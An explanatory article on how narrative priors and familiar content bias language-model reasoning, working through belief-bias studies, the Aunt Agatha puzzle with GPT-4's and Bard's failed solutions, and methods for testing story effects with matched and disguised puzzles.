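# How familiar story patterns pull language models away from stated premises

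## Premises, plausibility and story expectations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from an enormous body of text, and a good part of that text is stories. A question that resembles a familiar kind of story can draw the answer such stories usually have, even where the question itself rules that answer out. Two invented lines are enough to set up the problem:

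> Someone sitting at the dinner table poisoned Lady Marsh.
> The butler did not sit at the dinner table.

Suppose a puzzle about a poisoning at a country-house dinner states that the butler didn't do it. Anyone at the table could be guilty, but a reader who has met many butlers in such stories begins to suspect him anyway. Researchers have found that language models make roughly similar mistakes on riddles, murder puzzles and everyday questions. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from stories in particular, because few experiments separate their effect from that of familiarity in general.

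A *premise* is a statement that the task tells the solver to take as true, including any explicit rule. *Entailment* is the relation in which a conclusion must be true if all the premises are true; the two lines above entail that the butler is innocent. A *narrative prior* is an expectation about what happens, or who is responsible, that the solver has learned from many earlier stories and holds before weighing the present text. It often rests on a *genre template*, the set of roles and outcomes that a kind of story usually has. A murder mystery, for example, has a victim and several suspects, one of whom is the hidden killer. Templates are useful because they help a reader see quickly why a death early in the story matters. They do harm when they lead to a *reasoning shortcut*, a route to an answer that relies on surface resemblance and skips the inference the task requires. In the Aunt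 Agatha puzzle, a logic problem whose culprit is the victim, the template excludes the right answer because it does not treat the victim as a suspect.

### What predicting text teaches

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It receives a passage that breaks off at some point and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is large when the probability was low and shrinks to almost nothing as the probability approaches 1.

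Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to argue that better prediction requires more understanding. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked his listeners to imagine the last page, where the detective has gathered everybody and is about to name the criminal. The model has to predict the next word, which is the criminal's name.

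A model can lower its penalty on the culprit's name by working through the alibis, or by having learned that the culprit in detective novels is seldom the first person the police arrest. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the right name, so training reinforces both methods, and the second helps a little at the end of nearly every such book. The same training that teaches a model to continue "all men are mortal, and Socrates is a man" with "Socrates is mortal" also teaches it which characters tend to be guilty.

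A second stage of training turns the predictor into an assistant. In the talk, as summarized in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever said that developers use this stage to communicate to the network what they want from it, and that the stage teaches it no new knowledge. If so, whatever the network learned about plots in the first stage is still there when a user types in a puzzle.

### Deduction and abduction

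Whether a story expectation is a fault depends on the kind of reasoning the question requires. In *deduction*, the premises determine the answer. In *abduction*, the reasoner looks for the best explanation of something observed, and that explanation is at most probably correct. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact, which would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

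*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides abduction into generating candidate explanations and selecting among them. Generation can be as simple as recognising a known pattern. Selection may use simplicity or coherence with background knowledge. Prior expectations are useful in both steps. A detective with no idea who usually poisons whom would not know where to start, and a doctor who ignored how common each disease is would make worse diagnoses.

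Deduction is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion that already followed. If the two lines about Lady Marsh entail that the butler is innocent, they still entail it after ten pages on his gambling debts and the arsenic in his pantry. Such story details should therefore make no difference to a deductive answer. If accuracy changes when only these details change, something besides the premises is affecting the answers. This is why researchers build matched pairs, two versions of an item that differ in one detail. Abductive conclusions are different because a single new fact, such as the discovery that a letter was forged, can overturn them.

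A program can do deduction without any knowledge of the world. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a shared task on syllogisms, translates each argument into logical formulas and uses the theorem prover Prover9 to judge the argument from those formulas alone. Detective fiction is poor training in the difference between deduction and abduction, which is inference to the most plausible explanation. Sherlock Holmes calls his method deduction, but most of what he does is abduction.

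### How much a prior should count

Bayes' rule gives the proper exchange rate between expectation and evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 3 to 1 in favour correspond to a probability of 75%. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

> odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much better the evidence fits H than the alternative.

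Let H be "the butler did it" and let E be the pair of premises about the dinner table. If the butler did it, those premises cannot both be true, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is zero and the odds after E are zero. When the premises exclude a suspect, the prior odds make no difference, whether they were even or a million to one against him.

In ordinary life, people allow for misprints and lies. A solver who allows a small chance that the seating plan is wrong gives a small positive probability, instead of zero, to something the plan rules out, and a strong enough prior can then outweigh the plan. That may be sensible in a police investigation, but it is a mistake in a puzzle, where the instructions are to take the premises as true.

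A small extension of the formula shows what happens when a solver reads the evidence but gives it too little weight. Raise the likelihood ratio to a power w, where w = 1 is correct weighting and w = 0 ignores the evidence:

> odds after E = odds before E × (likelihood ratio)^w

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the story pattern puts the odds at 9 to 1 against the right answer, and the text favours the right answer by a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1.

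| Evidence exponent w | Calculation | Odds for the right answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 × 100 | about 11 to 1 | right answer wins |
| 0.4 | 1/9 × 6.3 | about 0.7 to 1 | wrong answer wins |

The favoured answer changes at an exponent of about 0.48. A solver can therefore give the evidence enough weight to move a long way towards the truth and still reach the wrong answer.

Zero raised to the power 0.4 is still zero, so mild neglect of the premises cannot lead a solver to choose a suspect whom the premises strictly exclude. To make that error, the solver must either drop the premise entirely or treat a rule as merely strong evidence. A wrong answer alone is also not enough to identify its cause. Even with w at 1, prior odds of 150 to 1 against the right answer make it lose by nearly the same margin as in the second row. The formula describes patterns of answers and does not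 imply that a model or a person performs the calculation.

### Schemas, scripts and belief bias

Psychologists studied such expectations long before language models existed. In the 1930s Frederic Bartlett used the word *schema* for the organised past experience through which people interpret new material. When his English readers retold a Native American ghost story, they made its strange details more familiar. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described *scripts*, stereotyped sequences of events such as a restaurant visit. Most people who hear that a man ordered soup and went home happy will assume that he ate it and paid. A genre template is the same kind of structure for a whole plot.

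*Belief bias* is the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions are believable. Researchers usually test for it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives two examples. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" is valid, but has a false conclusion because the first premise is false. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and his colleagues found that people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. People also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions,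 though this effect was weaker.

### Content effects in language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) brought this research to language models. A later revision added human participants. A *content effect* is the advantage a reasoner gains when the subject matter supports the correct inference. The researchers kept the logical structure fixed, changed the subject matter, and wrote new items so that the items could not have been in the models' training data. They tested five models (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5) and just under a thousand people on three tasks.

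The easiest task used comparisons, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?" People and models mostly answered correctly, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Syllogisms were harder, and every model and the human group did better on them when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. The main error, which Evans had also found, was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

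The third task was Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Many more people answer correctly when the same logic is applied to a drinking-age rule, with cards for beer, soda, 25 and 16, and they have to check the beer and the 16-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues found an advantage for realistic rules in people and in all five models, although in two of the models it fell just short of statistical significance. Among the human volunteers, only the slowest 15% beat chance, and only on the realistic rules.

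Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias and do not choose between them. Models may copy the faulty inferences that people have written down, or they may develop the bias independently, because most text is believable and favoring believable conclusions helps to predict it. The second explanation generalizes the argument about the detective's last page. But none of these tasks involves a story. The interference came from beliefs about seas and drinking ages, so the study is a precedent for narrative priors but not direct evidence of them.

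Those models are now old, and the best newer ones show almost none of this bias on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They took each model's accuracy when logic and belief agree and subtracted its accuracy when they conflict. The gap was under 2 points for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B. The average gap was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.9, for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

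The large gaps likely overstate belief bias. The set includes nonsense syllogisms about "blargs" and "zimons", whose conclusions count as unbelievable. As a result, most items in the "agree" group are invalid and most in the "conflict" group are valid. Based on the published counts, a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. This 52-point gap would look like belief bias even though the program ignored the content of the arguments. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this pattern, recognising only 16% of the valid arguments. The small gaps at the top of the table are more reliable, since those models answered almost everything correctly.

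*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this difficulty by measuring plausibility's effect separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaging the two. On its scale, 0 means plausibility has no influence and 1 means it fully determines the model's judgment. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it first reasoned step by step. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Across all ten models, step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced the effect.

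The effect of familiar content has been more persistent on Wason's card task. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) compared rules about what people must do ("If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves") with arbitrary rules about numbers and letters. Every model did better on the "must" rules, including the four that developers had trained to reason at length. Qwen3-14B got 97.5% of the "must" problems right and 52.5% of the arbitrary ones. The larger GPT-OSS model scored 100% and 70%. The arbitrary rules don't conflict with any belief, so the models do worse on them because they lack the help of familiar content.

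Recent models look worse outside strict deduction. When a hypothetical premise conflicts with what a model absorbed in training, the model often falls back on how the real world works. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) cites two 2025 studies of this pattern. *DERELAB* (2026) covers defeasible reasoning, in which new facts may overturn a conclusion, and tests for confirmation bias, the discounting of evidence against what one already believes. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 when it reasoned from defaults, which are statements that hold unless something interferes, and of 0.25 when it reasoned about properties that members inherit from a category. Of all these findings, this bias looks most like an evidence exponent below 1. This bias too shrank when Qwen3-32B ran in *thinking mode*, in which a model writes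 extended reasoning before it answers.

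## The Aunt Agatha puzzle: a murder whose culprit is the victim

The Aunt Agatha puzzle is older than language models. Pelletier (1986), in *Seventy-five problems for testing automatic theorem provers*, published it as a test for programs that search for a formal proof of a conclusion from given premises. It is now problem PUZ001 in the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a shared collection of test problems for such programs. Reworded, its premises are:

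- One of the residents of Dreadbury Mansion killed Aunt Agatha.
- The mansion has three residents: Agatha, the butler and Charles.
- Killers always hate the person they kill, and they are never richer than that person.
- Charles does not hate anyone whom Agatha hates.
- Agatha hates every person except the butler.
- The butler hates every person who is not richer than Agatha.
- The butler also hates every person whom Agatha hates.
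- Nobody hates every person.
- Agatha and the butler are two different people.

The question is who killed Agatha. The solution depends on reading "every person" literally, so that it includes the person doing the hating. In everyday English, "she hates everyone" usually means everyone else.

### The solution

1. Agatha hates every person except the butler, and she is not the butler. She therefore hates herself.
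2. Charles hates nobody whom Agatha hates, so he does not hate her. Killers hate their victims, so Charles did not kill her.
3. The butler hates every person whom Agatha hates, which means every person apart from himself. If he hated himself too, he would hate every person, and nobody does that. He therefore does not hate himself.
4. The butler hates every person who is not richer than Agatha. Since he does not hate himself, he must be richer than she is. Killers are never richer than their victims, so the butler did not kill her.
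5. One of the three residents did it, and only Agatha is left. She killed herself.

| Resident | Hates Agatha? | Richer than Agatha? | Could be the killer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | no | the premises leave this open | no |
| The butler | yes | yes | no |
| Agatha | yes | no | yes |

The premises don't include the fact that Charles is a different person from Agatha and the butler, but this also follows from them, because Agatha and the butler both hate Agatha and Charles does not.

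The puzzle is easy for computers. Alama (2012), in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, notes that many theorem provers solve it and prints a short proof found by one of them, E. The proof gives the killer a placeholder name, which stands for Agatha, the butler or Charles. It then introduces someone the butler does not hate. Agatha cannot hate this person either, because the butler hates everyone she hates. The only person she does not hate is the butler, so this person must be the butler himself, and the proof continues as above. E treats "killed" as a symbol with no meaning beyond what the premises state about it. Agatha is a candidate from the start because she lives in the mansion.

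### Where the mystery template interferes

A reader who takes the puzzle for a murder mystery assumes that the victim isn't the killer, and so starts with two suspects, Charles and the butler. The premises don't justify this assumption. They say that the killer lives in the mansion and that Agatha is one of its residents.

If Agatha is no longer considered a suspect, the butler is a tempting answer. Charles is easy to rule out, but the butler hates Agatha, so he has a motive. He is innocent because he is richer than she is, but proving that takes the longest chain of reasoning in the puzzle.

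Ruling out Agatha is not enough to make the butler guilty, though. Suppose a solver silently adds the premise that killer and victim are different people and then reasons without a mistake. Charles and the butler are both innocent, and there are no other suspects, so the solver should report that the premises contradict each other. To name the butler, the solver must also overlook or misjudge his wealth. Naming the butler therefore requires at least two errors, and a story expectation may explain only one of them.

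Past cases can lead a program to expect a certain kind of culprit. In *Solving Mutilated Problems*, Ramezani and Colton invented five earlier murder cases, each with three people, and gave them to Progol, an older kind of program that learns rules from examples. The killer and the victim were the same person in every case, and Progol learned that victims kill themselves, with no condition about hatred or money. When the researchers varied who killed whom, Progol learned that a killer hates the victim and is no richer than them. Both rules identify Agatha, but the first does so regardless of the evidence. The killer in detective novels is almost never the victim, so a program that learned from them could acquire a rule that clears Agatha whatever the evidence.

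### GPT-4's attempts

Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, gave the puzzle to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked for the killer's name with a detailed proof. GPT-4 restated the first two premises and immediately concluded that the killer had to be Charles or the butler, because they were the "only other residents" of the mansion. It ruled out the victim before using any of the rules about hatred or wealth.

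In the same reply, GPT-4 correctly cleared Charles, reasoning that Agatha hates herself and Charles hates no one she hates. It found that the butler hates Agatha and that the premises contain no information about his wealth. It then argued that because no one hates everyone, Agatha must at least not hate herself, and that this "confirms the idea" that she did not commit suicide, leaving the butler as the only suspect.

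The last argument contradicts the one that cleared Charles. It also applies the rule that nobody hates everyone to the wrong person, Agatha. She doesn't hate the butler, so she satisfies the rule whether or not she hates herself. The rule matters for the butler, but GPT-4 never applied it to him in the printed conversation.

Arkoudas kept pointing out errors, and the answers shifted back and forth:

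| What Arkoudas raised | Does Agatha hate herself, according to GPT-4? | GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | yes, then no | the butler |
| The contradiction about Agatha | no | the premises are inconsistent |
| "Everyone" is literal, and why is the butler now innocent? | yes, then no | the butler |
| The contradiction again | yes, then no | the premises are inconsistent |
| Agatha spares the butler, so she does not hate everyone | yes | the butler |
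| Is GPT-4 now convinced that the butler did it? | yes, no, then yes | the butler |

When GPT-4 first declared the premises inconsistent, it had taken "everyone" to mean every other person. This everyday reading does make the puzzle contradictory if applied throughout. The butler would hate Agatha, who is not richer than herself, and everyone Agatha hates. He would therefore hate everyone else, which the premise that no one hates everyone would now forbid. But GPT-4 reached its verdict by misreading the premise that the butler hates everyone Agatha hates as meaning that he hates no one else.

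GPT-4's next reply is hard to explain by genre alone. It listed all three residents and wrote that the killer must be one of them, which made the victim a suspect again. After eliminating Charles, it narrowed the field to Agatha and the butler, then ruled Agatha out again by misapplying the rule about hating everyone. When asked to justify that step, it argued at length that Agatha would count as hating everyone even though she did not hate the butler.

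Arkoudas then explained why this was wrong, and GPT-4 agreed that Agatha hates herself. She also cannot be richer than herself, so she met both conditions for being the killer. GPT-4 still wrote that there was "only one viable candidate", the butler, without discussing whether Agatha could be the killer. This passage fits the genre explanation better than any other in the transcript, because GPT-4 continued to exclude Agatha after dropping its faulty argument for excluding her.

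The rest of the conversation concerned the butler's money. GPT-4 first inferred that he and Agatha were equally rich. When Arkoudas claimed that the butler was richer, GPT-4 told him he was correct but then concluded that the butler was poorer. After another correction it went back to equal wealth, and after one more it agreed that the butler was richer and wrote that there was a paradox. In the last full reply that Arkoudas prints, the butler is richer than Agatha and killed her, which violates the rule that killers are never richer than their victims. Earlier, GPT-4 had assumed that the butler was the killer and used the same rule to conclude that he could not be richer.

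In the printed replies, GPT-4 twice withdrew its claim that the butler was the killer, and both times it said instead that the premises were inconsistent. It never named Agatha as the killer, so her innocence was the most stable conclusion in the conversation.

### Explanations that do not need detective stories

A firm expectation that victims are not culprits would produce that pattern, but a model could learn that expectation from ordinary usage alone, without detective stories. People who know that a woman took her own life say that she killed herself, so "someone killed Agatha" suggests another person, whether in a novel, a news report or a history book. The premise about killers and victims is also worded as if they were two parties. One way to check would be to replace killing with something people often do to themselves, and ask which member of a committee nominated Agatha.

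Arkoudas does not attribute the failure to genre. He argues that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable of reasoning" and reports that it solved none of the 21 problems he set. Several of the other problems involved no story and produced very similar failures. In one, GPT-4 had to arrange five pieces of furniture on a grid so that nothing stood to the right of piece E. It repeatedly placed something to the right of E and finally concluded that no valid arrangement existed, although Arkoudas gives one. In a problem about commuting times, it treated 8:45 as 30 minutes after 8:30. A model that loses track of rules this badly could fail the murder puzzle for the same reason.

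This explanation accounts very well for the contradictions and the trouble with the butler's wealth. It accounts less well for the replies about Agatha, since random slips should incriminate her at least occasionally. But the replies are not independent, because a chatbot's earlier answers remain in the text it continues. Once the first reply had cleared Agatha and named the butler, the later ones may have followed it. Fresh conversations would be needed to tell whether the model tends to give this answer anyway or was only repeating its first reply.

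*A Chat with Bard* (Sutcliffe, McKeown and Steen, 2025) offers a rough comparison from another model, Google's chatbot Bard, which has since been replaced by Gemini. Sutcliffe and colleagues posted a preprint in June 2023, so their test is as old as GPT-4's. Bard answered that Agatha killed herself, so the murder wording did not stop it from naming the victim as the culprit.

The proof was bad, however. The researchers translated it into formal logic and checked each step with software, and two steps failed. Bard inferred that Charles does not hate Agatha from the fact that Agatha hates Charles. The conclusion is true, but that fact implies only that Charles does not hate himself. Bard also inferred that the butler does not hate Agatha, because he hates Charles and no one hates everyone. That conclusion is false. Sutcliffe and colleagues suggest that people, and perhaps Bard, read the rule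 as "no one hates everyone else", and they confirm that this reading makes the premises contradictory.

When the researchers asked Bard to find the logical mistake in its reasoning, it inferred from "no one hates everyone" that Agatha does not hate herself, and concluded that the puzzle has no solution. GPT-4 had made the same mistake with that rule. The shared error suggests that the sentence is difficult, regardless of any bias the models had against treating a victim as the culprit.

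Sutcliffe and colleagues then disguised the puzzle without changing its logical structure. Agatha, the butler and Charles became Splot, Split and Splat, hating became "shmutzing" and killing became "bamboozling". Bard now answered that Split, who corresponds to the butler, had bamboozled Splot. It based this on the false claim that Split is not smaller than Splot, which in the original puzzle would mean that the butler is not richer than Agatha.

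The answer got worse without the murder-mystery vocabulary, though it should have improved if that vocabulary were the main source of the error. Bard made the same mistake as GPT-4, even though the text had no murder and the character was no longer a butler. This suggests that the character is a tempting answer for logical reasons, since he satisfies the condition about hatred and the condition about wealth is harder to check. The evidence against the genre explanation is weak, however, because the paper reports only one answer to each version. The disguise also changed more than the genre, since invented words are harder to follow than ordinary ones. A neutral rewording in plain English would be a fairer control.

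The disguise also hid the puzzle's identity, which may matter more. Sutcliffe and colleagues note that Bard could have had access to many solutions on the web. The page *who killed agatha*, which includes a program that solves the puzzle, describes it as a standard benchmark for theorem proving. If Bard was reproducing the published answer, that would explain why it named Agatha but gave an invalid proof, and why it failed once the names were gone.

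Recall also complicates GPT-4's result, because the model may well have seen the puzzle in training. Arkoudas's nine premises match Pelletier's almost word for word, and by 2023 Pelletier's puzzle had been in print for 37 years. Arkoudas, however, describes the puzzle as one he made up "a while back" and argues that his choice of problems rules out *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. If GPT-4 did see the puzzle in training, that did not help, and we can't tell from its failure whether the answer was stored somewhere in the model.

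One transcript is not enough to decide between these explanations. GPT-4's remark about the "only other residents" is what we would expect from either a mystery template or the ordinary use of "killed". Its later errors look like plain confusion about rules. The reply could also have more than one cause, with GPT-4 ruling out Agatha because of an expectation about victims and failing to clear the butler because of poor logic.

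Repeating the original puzzle with a current model would show little, because a correct answer might come from memory. *Verifying LLM Answers with ShZZaM and ATP*, a later TPTP talk, notes that language models have learned the notation in which the library stores its problems, so they have probably been trained on some of its contents. An altered puzzle would be more informative. Ramezani and Colton removed the rule that nobody hates everyone, and their constraint solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying all the rules, could no longer rule out the butler. The correct answer is then that either Agatha or the butler could be guilty, but a model reciting the published solution would still name Agatha alone. There appears to be no published result for a model from 2025 or 2026 on the original puzzle or any altered version.

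## How a test separates a story effect from an ordinary reasoning error

Suppose a model answers that the butler killed Agatha. It may have assumed that victims are never culprits, but it may also have lost track of the rule about wealth, recalled the answer to another puzzle, or guessed. The answer looks the same in every case, and asking the model to explain it doesn't reveal the cause, since GPT-4 gave Arkoudas several incompatible justifications for one verdict. Researchers instead change the question and see whether the answers change.

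### The controls

The basic tool is the matched pair, two versions of a puzzle in which changing one detail changes the answer. A model that always blames someone other than the victim would get most murder puzzles right, so its score on ordinary puzzles would not reveal this habit. It would fail a version in which the victim is the culprit. The strictest scoring gives credit only when both answers are right. If the right answers are yes for one version and no for the other, a model that always answers yes scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

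*Neutral rewording* keeps the logic and removes the genre's vocabulary. If the error disappears, the logic was not too hard for the model. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did something similar with famous puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one, chameleons of three colours change colour when they meet, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. With 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, they can't. The researchers changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial because the two equal groups can pair off. They then retold the trivial version with football fans who switch teams. Across the puzzles they changed this way, every model did better on the retold versions than on those that still resembled the famous originals.

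Changing the characters' names, as the WhoDunIt benchmark does with detective stories, is a narrower control for memory of a particular text. It is useful because a model that has learned a novel's plot can name the murderer without following any clues. But names also carry expectations, so replacing "the butler" with "Mr Hale" removes a cliché as well as a memory cue.

Another control removes the misleading cue and keeps everything else the same. In the Lady Marsh case, the experimenter could replace the arsenic in the butler's pantry with a jar of plums. This is fairer than deleting the sentence, which would also shorten the question.

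Finally, researchers can count how many of the errors are the *template answer*, the one that would be right for the familiar version of the story. A model that reasons badly but has no bias should spread its errors over the wrong options. The spread may be uneven because some wrong answers are tempting for logical reasons, so the proper comparison is with the errors on a neutral rewording. In the Agatha puzzle, both wrong names belong to people other than the victim, so every wrong name fits the template. The count is informative there only if the solver may also answer that the premises contradict each other or don't settle the question.

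### A two-by-two test on the Aunt Agatha puzzle

These controls work best together. A two-by-two test needs two puzzles, one whose answer fits the murder template and one whose answer doesn't, with each puzzle written once as a murder and once in neutral terms.

The original puzzle does not fit the template, but changing only the victim, from Agatha to the butler, and keeping all the rules produces one that does. Agatha does not hate the butler, and the third step of the solution showed that the butler does not hate himself. Killers hate their victims, so Charles killed the butler.

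In the neutral wording, the residents become members of a committee and the butler becomes the treasurer. Killing becomes nominating, hating becomes trusting, and being richer becomes being older. People often nominate themselves, so the wording doesn't discourage self-nomination as an answer. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Wording | Answer fits the murder template | Answer defies it |
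|---|---|---|
| Murder | Who killed the butler? (Charles) 90% | Who killed Agatha? (Agatha) 60% |
| Neutral | Who nominated the treasurer? (Charles) 85% | Who nominated Agatha? (Agatha) 80% |

The estimate of the genre effect is a difference of differences:

> (90 − 60) − (85 − 80) = 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points

The 5-point gap in the neutral row reflects ordinary difficulty, because the question about Agatha requires the rule about wealth (or age) and the question about the butler doesn't. Someone who looked only at the murder row would miss this and attribute all 30 points to the genre. The other 25 points include both effects a template should have. The murder wording lowered accuracy by 20 points on the question about Agatha, and raised it by 5 points on the question about the butler, where the template pointed to the right answer. Comparing only the two Agatha questions would leave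 out that 5-point gain.

The estimate also needs enough data. With n independent answers in each cell, each from a fresh conversation, its standard error is:

> √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n]

For n = 100, the standard error is about 8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 40 points. For n = 20, it is about 18 points, and the interval includes zero. Even a thousand answers would measure the effect only for this puzzle, so a claim about murder mysteries in general requires many different puzzles. The puzzles must also be hard enough, because the test can't detect an effect if the model gets nearly everything right in all four cells.

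A clear 25-point effect would not prove that detective fiction is responsible, because the ordinary use of "killed" could also produce it. A third row could present the case as a coroner's report, which keeps the killing but is a kind of text in which suicide is a common finding. If the effect were just as large there, the word "killed" would be a more likely cause than detective fiction.

*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) uses a similar test for social stereotypes, comparing generic, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of logic puzzles. Most models solved almost none of the 4×4 puzzles completely, and the few they did solve were mostly stereotypical versions.

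### Famous grid puzzles in disguise

The best-known grid puzzles involve five neighbours who differ in nationality, house colour, drink, pet and brand of tobacco. The solver uses about fifteen clues to work out who lives where. Two of these puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", are widely available online with their solutions. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) used this pair to test how much models depend on the familiar words. Their benchmark is called Mystery-Zebra.

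The researchers translated each clue into symbols, so that "the dog-owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then put different words back. The mildest version only rephrased the clues. Others replaced one to five of the categories, for example turning drinks into hobbies. Another kept the categories but replaced every item, so that yellow became azure. The logic was the same in every version. Nine models had to fill in the whole five-by-five grid, and their score was the share of cells they got right. Placing each item at random within its row would score 20% on average.

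GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell to about 20% when all five categories were new, and also when the categories stayed the same and only the items in them changed. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did well with up to two new categories but worse with more. On the Zebra puzzle, R1 was the only model to score significantly above chance when more than two categories changed, and its scores were erratic.

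Awkward phrasing does not explain the drop. Most models did better on the rephrased Zebra puzzle than on the original, and GPT-4o-mini reached 97%, the highest score on any version of that puzzle. However, some substitutions were odd. One set of occupations included "motorbikemaster", apparently because replacing "blue" also changed the cigar brand Bluemaster. Beyer and Reed also tested only three versions of each disguise.

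R1's mistakes are the best evidence that it recalled the published grid. When only some categories were new, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its errors in the changed ones. Because the rows depend on one another, a solver working from the clues would be unlikely to make errors only in the changed rows, while one that remembered the grid could easily do so.

This is a large effect of wording. The familiar wording helped the models because the remembered answer was also the right one, and replacing the words removed that help. The effect differs from the one suspected in the Agatha puzzle because no template pulled a model towards a wrong answer.

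When the puzzle is new, a familiar theme may matter little. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) uses generated puzzles, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini seemed to reason as well about smørrebrød, Danish open sandwiches, as about the classic houses. Adding five irrelevant clues, however, lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. The contrast with Mystery-Zebra suggests that the GPT models relied more on those two puzzles than on the general idea of neighbours in a row. But o3-mini is also a stronger reasoner than most of the models Beyer and Reed tested.

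### The prisoner's dilemma without prisoners

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners separately choose whether to cooperate with each other or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. A famous strategy for repeated games, tit for tat, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

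In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, so that each had the consequences the other used to have. A player guided by the rules should then swap its choices too. If it defected in 10% of the standard games, it should defect in 90% of the games with swapped labels.

GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Mistral-Nemo, played the first round 20 times in each condition, with and without written reasoning. Ong used three wordings. The first named the game, the second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and the third was a neutral version in which the choices were X and Y and the players lost dollars instead of years. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or Y in the neutral version, with the standard payoffs and then the flipped ones.

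| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, flipping the payoffs did not change the models' choices, and both models wrote that they were following tit for tat. With neutral wording, the flip moved the choices most of the way to a full swap. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the flip changed choices by 95 points in the neutral version and by none in the named one, so the difference of differences is 95 points.

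GPT-4o still recognised the game when only its name was removed, and its written reasoning mixed the familiar rules with the new ones. It gave the correct new penalties for when both players made the same choice, but it said a lone defector would go free, which was true only in the familiar game. Transcripts rarely show so clearly that an expectation has replaced a premise.

In this middle condition, GPT-4o defected in 7 of 20 flipped games when it reasoned first and in 14 of 20 when it didn't. Ong suggests that reasoning may reinforce presumptions. The samples are small, though, and with neutral wording GPT-4o followed the payoffs more closely when it reasoned.

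The neutral version changed the stakes as well as the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Both models date from 2024. The experiment shows only whether the choice of first move follows the rules, not which move is best. The wording Ong removed belonged to a famous game with a famous strategy, which is more specific than a genre.

### When the "wrong" answer is reasonable

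All of these tests depend on the experimenter knowing the right answer. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right answer can be doubtful. It re-examines a 2024 study that had found language models worse than people at understanding supposedly simple sentences. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is "no", but many readers will suppose that someone kissed her back. The text leaves the question open, since even "no" depends on assuming that every kiss is mentioned.

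Actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting, appeared in 40% of the questions. People and the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini, made more errors on those questions. Human accuracy was about 90% in the original study. In the new experiment, with 120 participants, it was 85.2% for those who could look back at the text while answering and 73.0% for those who couldn't.

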